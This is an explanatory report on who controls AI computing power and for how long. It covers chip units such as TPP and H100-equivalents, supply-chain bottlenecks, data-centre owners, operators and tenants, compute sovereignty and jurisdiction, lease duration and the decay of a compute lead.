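# Concentrated Access to Computing Power: Control, Duration, Measurement and Rules Among Allies

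## What computing power is and why a few can hold it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. Advanced AI needs so much of it that developers train and run their systems on thousands of specialised chips in industrial buildings called data centres. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon also designs its own. Few companies can make such chips, and few can afford them in bulk. Most of the world's stock belongs to a handful of US technology companies. *AI chips*, a set of data pages from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This concentration matters for security because whoever controls access to the chips has a large say in who can build the most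 capable AI.

### Speed, totals, training and inference

People use the word "compute" for two quantities. One is speed, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs each second, often written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). The other is the total number of operations a job takes, which equals speed multiplied by time.

The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that has become the field's standard point of comparison, performs at its peak about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day. A hundred H100s perform 1.7 × 10²² operations in a day, and ten H100s need ten days for the same total. In theory, then, a party with few chips can match a party with many by running them for longer. In practice the trade is less exact, because large models don't fit in the memory of a few chips and, as *Transformative AI and Compute* cautions, the speeds on a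 chip's datasheet are peaks that assume ideal conditions. The difference between speed and total operations also matters in law, because export rules limit the speed of a chip, while several governments have rules for AI models that start to apply above a total number of operations.

One of the two uses of chips in AI is training, in which a model learns from data. It takes many chips, wired closely together, for weeks or longer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used in notable training runs had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The GPU performance a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of that growth came from developers buying more chips.

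Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time a chatbot answers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. Across all users, inference takes the larger share of AI computing. Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT. The difference in scale between one copy and a popular service affects how well AI can be controlled through chips. Someone who steals a finished model can run it on a small amount of hardware that nobody is likely to notice, but needs a large stock of chips to run it on the scale of a large company.

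### Two units: H100-equivalents and TPP

A data centre may hold several generations of chips from several designers, so the number of chips is a poor measure of its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts mixed stocks into H100-equivalents by dividing each type of chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It is much larger now, since the capacity designers sell each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

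US export law has a unit of its own, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a single chip. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

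where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. The bit length is there because chips work faster on shorter numbers. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, and without a correction a designer could make a chip look twice as powerful by quoting its speed on cruder arithmetic.

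Working out the H100's TPP takes one precaution. Nvidia lists the chip's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its machines, explains: the figure assumes a shortcut for networks in which many of the numbers are zero, and without it the speed is half. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, and

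2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits, the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Using the advertised 3,958 in the formula gives twice the correct score.

Nvidia (2022) gives the 16-bit speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor, as 312 trillion operations a second, which makes its TPP 4,992. One of the thresholds in BIS's chip rules is 4,800, so the A100 is just above it and the H100 is at more than three times that level. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100-equivalent, which is also the ratio of the two chips' TPPs. The two units will usually agree this closely, but they can differ more on newer chips because BIS takes the highest score at any bit length, while Epoch AI uses 8 bits where it can.

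Both units measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a weakness for inference because inference also depends on how fast a chip can reach its memory and exchange data with other chips. When Epoch AI took those factors into account, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute. BIS seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) pairs a TPP limit with a limit on memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents are still the best common unit for comparing holders, but two stocks of chips with the same H100-equivalent total may be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

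### From designer to user

A chip passes through several industries between its design and the person who runs a model on it, and nearly all of these industries have few competitors.

Making AI chips starts with design, and the main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that a leading chip takes a year or longer to design, at firms with tens of thousands of employees.

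Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a fabricator. For nearly all advanced AI chips, that fabricator is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because almost no other company can manufacture reliably at close to atomic scale. TSMC in turn depends on a few suppliers. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies expands. Huawei, cut off from TSMC by US controls, relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

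The finished chips go to data-centre owners, whose main barriers are money and electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. The leading machine's cost and power demand had both been roughly doubling every year. The expense is straining even the largest owners, the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed in June 2026 that their combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

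Many owners are also cloud providers, which rent out chips over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. A newcomer must first acquire a large stock of chips, then win customers who have already built their work around another provider's system. Narechania (2025) notes in *The AI Technology Stack* that switching providers can be difficult and costly.

Users, including AI developers, are at the end of the chain. The most prominent developers mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) finds that, as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran predominantly on other companies' chips. Amazon, for example, owns the data centre at New Carlisle, which in March 2026 was the largest in the world at about 690,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Some companies have several roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity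 and trains its own models. Even so, Google's AI laboratory cannot use all the chips Google owns, because some are rented to others.

Some of these bottlenecks are harder to get around than others. xAI, founded in 2023, had the world's largest AI data centre by September 2024, so a newcomer with enough capital can quickly become a major owner. But no amount of spending has yet produced a company that can match ASML in lithography.

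### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

The concentration of the supply chain is one of four properties that, Sastry and colleagues argue, make compute a practical handle for governing AI. The others are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Their argument is comparative. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and they rate each of these, along with the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same properties:

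| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, and how far to trust them varies by column.

Large AI clusters are easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building supplied with that much power shows up in permits and on satellite images. But an owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Even when a data centre is found, its use may be unclear from the outside. Most large data centres hold ordinary computers rather than AI chips, and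 those with AI chips may use them to recommend films.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip controls its network connection and power supply, and can cut off an unwanted user by disconnecting either one. Even a hacker loses access once the owner notices. Data and algorithms are harder to control, because although their owners can keep them secret, once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

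Chips are quantifiable because people can count them and look up their specifications, which they can't do for talent. But chips are hard to count when someone is hiding them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, a range whose top is more than five times its bottom. The smuggling also shows a limit to excludability. The holder of a chip can easily shut others out, but a government has a much harder time keeping a foreign buyer from getting chips that the government doesn't hold.

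Sastry and colleagues cite Nvidia as supplying over 90% of GPUs for data centres. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is lower, at 66%, because it covers all the main AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. On either count, a regulator has only a few firms to deal with at the top of the supply chain.

Compute also differs from data and algorithms in being rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for everyone else. Suppose two laboratories share one H100, and each has a job that would keep it fully busy for ten days. If they take turns, one finishes on day 10 and the other on day 20. If they run both jobs at once, each gets at best half the chip's speed, so neither finishes before day 20. The owner can split an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts, which helps when jobs are too small to keep the whole chip busy, but the parts still share the speed of one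 chip. By contrast, both laboratories can download and use the same research paper without slowing each other down.

Concentrated holdings of chips can hurt outsiders because computing power is rivalrous, meaning that one user's use of it leaves less for others. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day at peak. Its owner might rent the chips by the hour to thousands of businesses, none of which gets enough to train a leading model. Or a single tenant might hold all of them for a year, with the right to exclude everyone else. That tenant could build a model far beyond what the displaced customers could train, perhaps one that is good at writing computer viruses, and then run thousands of copies of it. The H100-equivalents, the TPP and the power bill can be identical in the two cases, so whether the chips are harmless or dangerous depends on who can use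 them, who can shut others out, and for how long.

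## Who controls a data centre: host, owner, operator, tenant and supplier

Control of computing hardware is the power to decide who may use it and to stop that use. Access is the practical ability to run one's own work on it. Different parties often hold the two. A company that rents a thousand chips has access to them, but it loses that access if the owner ends the lease. The owner keeps long-term control but can't use the chips itself during the lease.

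At a large data centre, at least six parties have some power over the machines:

| Party | What it can do | What it usually cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host state | Tax, inspect or seize the site | Run the machines without skilled staff |
| Owner | Sell the chips or lease them out | Use capacity it has leased to others |
| Operator | Admit users and stop their work | Defy the courts where it does business |
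| Tenant | Decide what runs on the capacity it rents | Stay on once the operator cuts it off |
| Chip supplier and its government | Withhold new chips, spare parts and software updates | Switch off chips already in place |
| State where the operator has its headquarters | Order the operator to hand over data or drop a customer | Enforce the order on site if the host state objects |

Most of these are powers to stop or hinder use. Normally only the owner and the operator can let a new user in, but any of the six can hinder an existing one, some much faster than others. An operator can suspend an account in minutes, whereas if a supplier refuses further sales, the installed chips keep running and the harm builds up as parts fail and competitors buy newer models. A supplier's government has the most power before the chips arrive. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt,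 Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia chips.

### Location, provider and chip vendor

Governments that worry about depending on foreign hardware often speak of "compute sovereignty". Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide this idea into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply their chips.

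A census of where cloud providers offer AI chips covered nine companies that together have about 70% of the world market: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). It counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a customer can choose as the place to run its work. Providers list their regions, and the chips available in each, on their public websites. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and these were in just 33 countries. Nine of the 33 had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

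The picture changes a good deal between the level of territory and the level of provider, for which The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* has the figures:

| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions run by its companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

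The EU hosts 27 AI regions, slightly more than the United States. But European providers run only six AI regions anywhere, so American or Chinese companies must run at least 21 of those in the EU. By the same subtraction, US companies run at least 61 AI regions outside the United States. Even fewer countries supply the chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford research, shows that only the United States and China have domestic vendors and that US companies account for more than 95% of AI accelerators.

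So the number of "sovereign" countries depends on what must be domestic. Thirty-three countries qualify if only territory counts. If the provider must also be domestic, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify, and if the chips must be domestic too, only two countries do.

The census is a better guide to where customers can rent AI chips than to how many chips there are, because it counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. In an earlier round, carried out in October 2023 and reported in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22. But eight of the world's nine regions with H100s were American, and most Chinese regions offered the V100, a chip from 2017. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential,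 and none of the ten experts the team interviewed would or could give a figure. In the later census, the United States has 20% of AI regions, but Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of recent AI compute is there. The method also leaves out small local providers and private clusters, and some of the world's largest AI data centres are private clusters.

### Location is not jurisdiction

There is a good argument for starting with territory, because a state can send inspectors to a building on its own soil. Enforcing its laws on machines abroad is harder, and other states may contest it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that states hosting AI compute are better placed than others to impose rules on it.

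Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, object that territory is only one ground on which a state may claim jurisdiction. International law also recognises the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to comply with government demands for data, even when the data is stored abroad. Both Germany and the United States can therefore claim jurisdiction over a data centre in Frankfurt with an American operator.

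To estimate how common this is, Richardson and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, some running and some only planned, worth $360 billion in all. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Taking value as a stand-in for computing power, and adding the 54% of world capacity that is on US soil, they get

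0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

as the share of the world's computing power over which the US government might claim jurisdiction. With the AI figure in place of the general one, it is 80%.

Richardson and colleagues say these numbers are rough. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, and 36% of the value has no known operator. Where the operator is known, the US share is about 75%, and if the unknown part were similar, the total would be around 88%. But Chinese investments are under-reported, which pushes the estimate up. Epoch AI's customs data are a partial check. If US companies operate none of the 10% in China and 56% of the 18% in other countries, the total is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or 82%. The two calculations share an input, so they aren't independent, but about four-fifths seems a reasonable guess for AI.

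A government that claims jurisdiction does not necessarily have control. Whether the US government could make a company cut off a customer in a foreign data centre depends on its power to enforce the order, its agreements with the host state, and the company's willingness to obey. The host state could order the same company to keep the customer connected. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise, I think correctly, as an admission that such an order is possible.

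### Ownership is not operational control

The owner of a data centre may neither run it nor use it, which is a weakness of analysing control at the provider level too. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100-equivalents. But Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as Google's own paying users.

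In Europe, cloud companies now deliberately separate ownership from operation in products they sell as "sovereign clouds". Meinhardt and colleagues sort these by who runs them. In the simplest kind, a US company owns and operates everything and adds technical safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so they can make their data unreadable to Microsoft at any time. Microsoft can still turn off the machines, however.

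Other sovereign clouds have a local operator. S3NS, a French company majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology and decides who gets administrative access. This is meant to ensure that a US demand for data would have to go to a French company under French law. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud also has European staff, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection to be narrower. The strictest sovereign clouds, bought mostly by defence and intelligence agencies, run in the customer's own secure buildings with no connection to the provider's global network. They offer the best protection against a remote shutdown, though there are doubts about how isolated some of them are.

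### Who can use the chips, and who can stop them

**OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. The two developers can use these chips but rent most of them, chiefly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These landlords can cut off access to the chips they rent out, and the US government might do so by ordering them to. Other cloud customers cannot use this capacity or free it up.

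Having several landlords limits what any one of them can do to a tenant. About 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents were at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, so losing that site would have removed at most half its compute. Tenants this large also have some bargaining power, since a landlord who evicts them loses a great deal of rent. But the dependence is mutual. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to huge cloud bills while its own customers are free to leave. Anthropic may not remain only a tenant, since its stock-market filing includes plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

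xAI, which develops the Grok models, built the Colossus 1 supercomputer in Memphis and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) puts the capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Epoch AI converts to about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX had its own reasons for the deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

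While the lease runs, only Anthropic can use Colossus 1. xAI's researchers can't, even though their parent company, SpaceX, owns it. But SpaceX can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, as can Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The filing gives a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger neighbour, Colossus 2.

Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Euronews (2026) noted that the press release had no such condition and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. If the clause exists, it would mainly let SpaceX take the chips back faster, because SpaceX can already do so with three months' notice.

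Several companies share Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists four users in November 2026: Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the AI companies Cursor and Reflection. The site has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as Colossus 1, but a tenant has only its own portion, so the size of the site is a poor guide to what any one tenant could train.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. A department of the Abu Dhabi government sponsors the project. The US company Oracle operates the cloud on infrastructure from the Emirati company G42, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

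Government bodies and regulated industries in the emirate can use the hardware. At least three parties can stop them: Oracle by closing accounts, the Emirati authorities by seizing the site, and the US government by giving orders to Oracle. Nvidia can't stop them in the short run, though it could refuse to supply replacements. If Washington and Abu Dhabi gave Oracle opposite orders, Abu Dhabi would have the building and the chips, but it might not be able to run them for long without Oracle's software and engineers. Keeping government data inside the emirate, one of the project's stated aims, doesn't solve that problem.

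Microsoft sells its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own hardware. Epoch AI estimates that counting this hardware as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, or some 400,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's customers can use the chips within the limits of the service, and Microsoft can stop them. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but has no operational control, so it can't move the chips to its own training runs or decide which customer goes first. Under the definitions used here, this is therefore Microsoft's compute.

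### What remains of the word "sovereign"

CNAS counts a government-backed AI project as sovereign if it serves national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 it had found 184 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed US partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

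CNAS concludes that most sovereign projects rely heavily on foreign technology, overwhelmingly American. Counting only declared partnerships would put the US share at about half, but this understates the dependence. The entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, lists eleven partners, all Korean, yet SK Telecom trained the model on more than a thousand Nvidia H200 chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project outside the United States whose GPUs they could identify. The share of projects with no declared foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. Some of that rise may reflect real independence, but a project can also fall into this group if it buys American chips and doesn't list the seller as a partner.

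If a country moves its work from an American cloud to its own data centre, an American operator can no longer close its account. The country still needs American chips, so CNAS describes the move as shifting exposure from one layer to another. Even the United States isn't sovereign in the strictest sense, since it depends on Taiwan to manufacture its best chips.

The word "sovereignty" is more useful when a government says which power it wants to take away from whom. A locally operated cloud can help against foreign demands for data, and a disconnected one can help against a remote shutdown, but neither helps against a refusal to sell more chips. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act partly provides this precision. According to Tech Policy Press, it has four tiers of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure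 is.

A host country can depend on foreign companies as well as foreign governments. OpenAI was to be a central partner in Stargate UK, a project that Britain had counted on for its sovereign AI plans. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved the project unilaterally. Britain's jurisdiction over the sites did not allow it to make OpenAI go ahead with the investment.

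## How long access lasts and why duration changes its value

Four lengths of time affect how much a party gets out of its access to computing power. Time of use is how long its work runs on the chips. Tenure is how long ownership, a contract, a licence or a treaty guarantees it access. Notice is how much warning it gets before someone withdraws that access, and replacement time is how long it then needs to get equivalent capacity elsewhere.

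For the same chips, the length of a contract, the time a customer needs them and the time it can count on having them can differ widely. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, has initial rental terms that average four years, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). A customer with a four-year contract might train one model in ten weeks and then have little use for the chips. Anthropic may well want Colossus 1 for years, but because of the 90-day notice clause it can count on only the next 90 days. An owner's access has no end date, though a government can seize a building without notice.

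### Capacity, time and utilisation

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, so a realistic total needs a third factor besides speed and time:

total operations = capacity × time × utilisation

where capacity is the number of chips times the peak speed of each, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

Suppose one laboratory has 700 H100s for twelve months and another has 5,000 for one month. The smaller cluster provides 8,400 chip-months and the larger one 5,000. If each chip averages 384 trillion operations a second, about 39% of its 16-bit peak, the smaller cluster performs 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total and the larger one 5.0 × 10²⁴.

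The larger cluster is still better for urgent work. It finishes a job of 3,500 chip-months in 21 days, while the smaller one takes five months. If both laboratories start on 1 January, the one with 5,000 chips stays ahead in total computation until early August, even though its access ended in January.

### What 73 days of access produced

South Korea's A.X K1 model is a real case of short access. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the original plan: 1,024 H200s for 75 days, at 384 trillion operations a second each. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed.) That comes to

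1,024 × 75 × 86,400 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.55 × 10²⁴ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The chips were slower than planned. In tests on 64 servers, each chip initially performed only 95 trillion operations a second, because the network between the servers limited its speed. At that rate the planned run would have taken about ten months. The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips, which raised the speed to 261 trillion, and further adjustments brought it to 302 trillion. Together these changes roughly tripled the speed, which had the same effect as tripling the number of chips. But the speed was still well below the plan, and the run would have taken about 95 days on 1,024 chips. SK Telecom therefore expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips several days into the run, and pretraining, the longest stage of training, took about 73 days.

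The whole project lasted about four months. The resulting model scored 89.8 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly above DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.4) and GLM-4.6 (86.0), two leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 36, far below their 53 and 54. So a company with about 1,500 chips for ten weeks could produce a model competitive in some areas with good open models of the time.

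SK Telecom couldn't have trained a leading closed model by using its 1,536 chips for longer. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 370 times the computation SK Telecom planned for A.X K1. At their best measured speed, its chips would need 64 years for that much computation. Extra time can make up for a moderate shortage of chips, but with a shortage this large, the chips would wear out long before training finished.

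### Why a lead decays

A party that keeps the same chips while the rest of the world buys more has a shrinking share of the total. If world capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

share = initial share ÷ *g*ᵗ

If world capacity triples each year, a fixed amount of computing power falls to a third of its starting share in one year and a ninth in two. Tripling roughly matches Epoch AI's early 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. Growth has since slowed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold.

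| Yearly growth of world capacity | Share left after one year | Share left after two years | Time to lose half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 8.7 months |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 7.6 months |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 7.0 months |

The lowest of these rates is probably the best guide to the near future. Chip sales are doubling every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023 according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at about the same rate. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

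In January 2026, Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, about 2% of the world's 15 million. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year and Colossus 1 stays the same size, its share will fall to 0.8% in January 2027 and 0.3% a year later. Colossus 1 doubled in size within six months, but Amazon's New Carlisle site still overtook it as the largest AI data centre in June 2025. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

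The early part of a period of access is therefore worth much more than the later part, at least to a party competing with others. Suppose a four-year lease on a fixed number of chips is valued at each moment by its share of world capacity. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the first year provides 63% of the lease's total value. A measure of concentration that ignores duration would weight all four years equally.

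Some dangers, however, depend on how much computing power a holder has rather than on its share of the total. A cluster that is big enough to train a model for writing computer viruses is still big enough after everyone else has bought more chips. Better methods can even make the cluster more useful. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the successor to A.X K1. The company budgeted 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days for the new model. That is about a third as many chip-days as A.X K1 took, and less computation in total, because a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H200. Yet A.X K2 did better across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. SK Telecom attributes the improvement largely to better training data. The holder of a fixed stock of chips may therefore be able to do more with it over time, even as its advantage over rivals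 shrinks.

### How long the chips last

Even an owner loses access when the chips wear out or become too old to be worth running. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a range of three to six years for replacing chips and servers, and assumes four years in its calculations.

Companies disagree about where in this range the true lifespan falls, partly because assuming a longer life lowers the yearly costs they report. CoreWeave assumes six years, the Dutch cloud company Nebius four, and Scaleway, in Paris, three. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, as National Law Review notes. Some outsiders think even the cautious companies are too optimistic. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three years, citing physical wear and rapid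 obsolescence, and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of about three years, based on when a chip's revenue stops covering its costs.

Much of this dispute is about profit. A cloud company with limited electricity may replace a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same power. A government that could not buy new chips would keep the old ones running until they failed, so the longer estimates are often the relevant ones for security. CoreWeave has also succeeded in renting out its chips again after the initial term, which suggests that many are still useful after four years. Old chips are much less useful for staying ahead, because a fixed stock keeps only 6% of its original share after three years of 2.6-fold annual growth.

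### What outlasts access

When access ends the computation stops, but the holder keeps what the chips have already produced.

A trained model is a file that its developer can copy to other machines. CNAS reports that SK Telecom released A.X K1 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. If the company had lost all its chips the next day, the model would still have been available to anyone with enough hardware to run it. A.X K2 surpassed A.X K1 within about eight months, but the older model can still do everything it could when it was new.

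Stolen secrets may last much longer. A spy agency that uses a cluster for a month to break into a ministry's network keeps the stolen documents afterward. How long they stay valuable depends on their content. A password is useful until somebody changes it, while a weapon design might be useful for decades.

An attacker can use a newly discovered software flaw until users install a fix, which can be some time after the fix exists. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. An attacker with exclusive access to a model could look for flaws that nobody else knows about, and keep the list after losing that access.

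It is harder to say how long a head start in research lasts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it can grow, because better models bring in customers and money and help a developer build the next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model matches the cyber capabilities of the best closed models after six to seven months. That figure is for a lead at a fixed level of capability. A developer that keeps improving its models can stay six months ahead for years, but only with continued access to chips. If it loses access, it probably has about half a year before others catch up with what it already has. That may be too short to earn back the cost of a data centre, but it is long enough to carry out a cyberattack.

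### Notice and replacement time

A party that depends on someone else's chips is exposed if

replacement time > notice + reserves

where reserves are the time for which it can keep its essential work going on whatever it still controls.

Building new capacity is the slowest way to replace what was lost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a major operator needs to bring a 100-megawatt AI data centre to first operation, and assume that the whole site is running twelve months later. The last column of the table subtracts three months' notice, the same period as at Colossus 1, from the time to first operation.

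| Country | Months to first operation | Months to full operation | Months of reserves needed after three months' notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 | 19 |
| United States | 24 | 36 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 | 31 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 | 37 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 | 39 |

The order of the countries is more reliable than the exact numbers. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from Epoch AI's data on large projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues are getting longer, then averaged the two. They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries, where they had data on fewer projects. Timelines also vary widely between projects. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took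 13 months, while the American company Colt needed six years after buying land in Mumbai. The UAE estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran, which add six months to a year in the researchers' scenarios.

These estimates are probably too low for a party that has just lost its access. They count from when a developer announces the project or begins construction, so they leave out most of the early work of finding land and getting permits. They also assume that the builder can buy chips, which a country under export controls may not be able to do.

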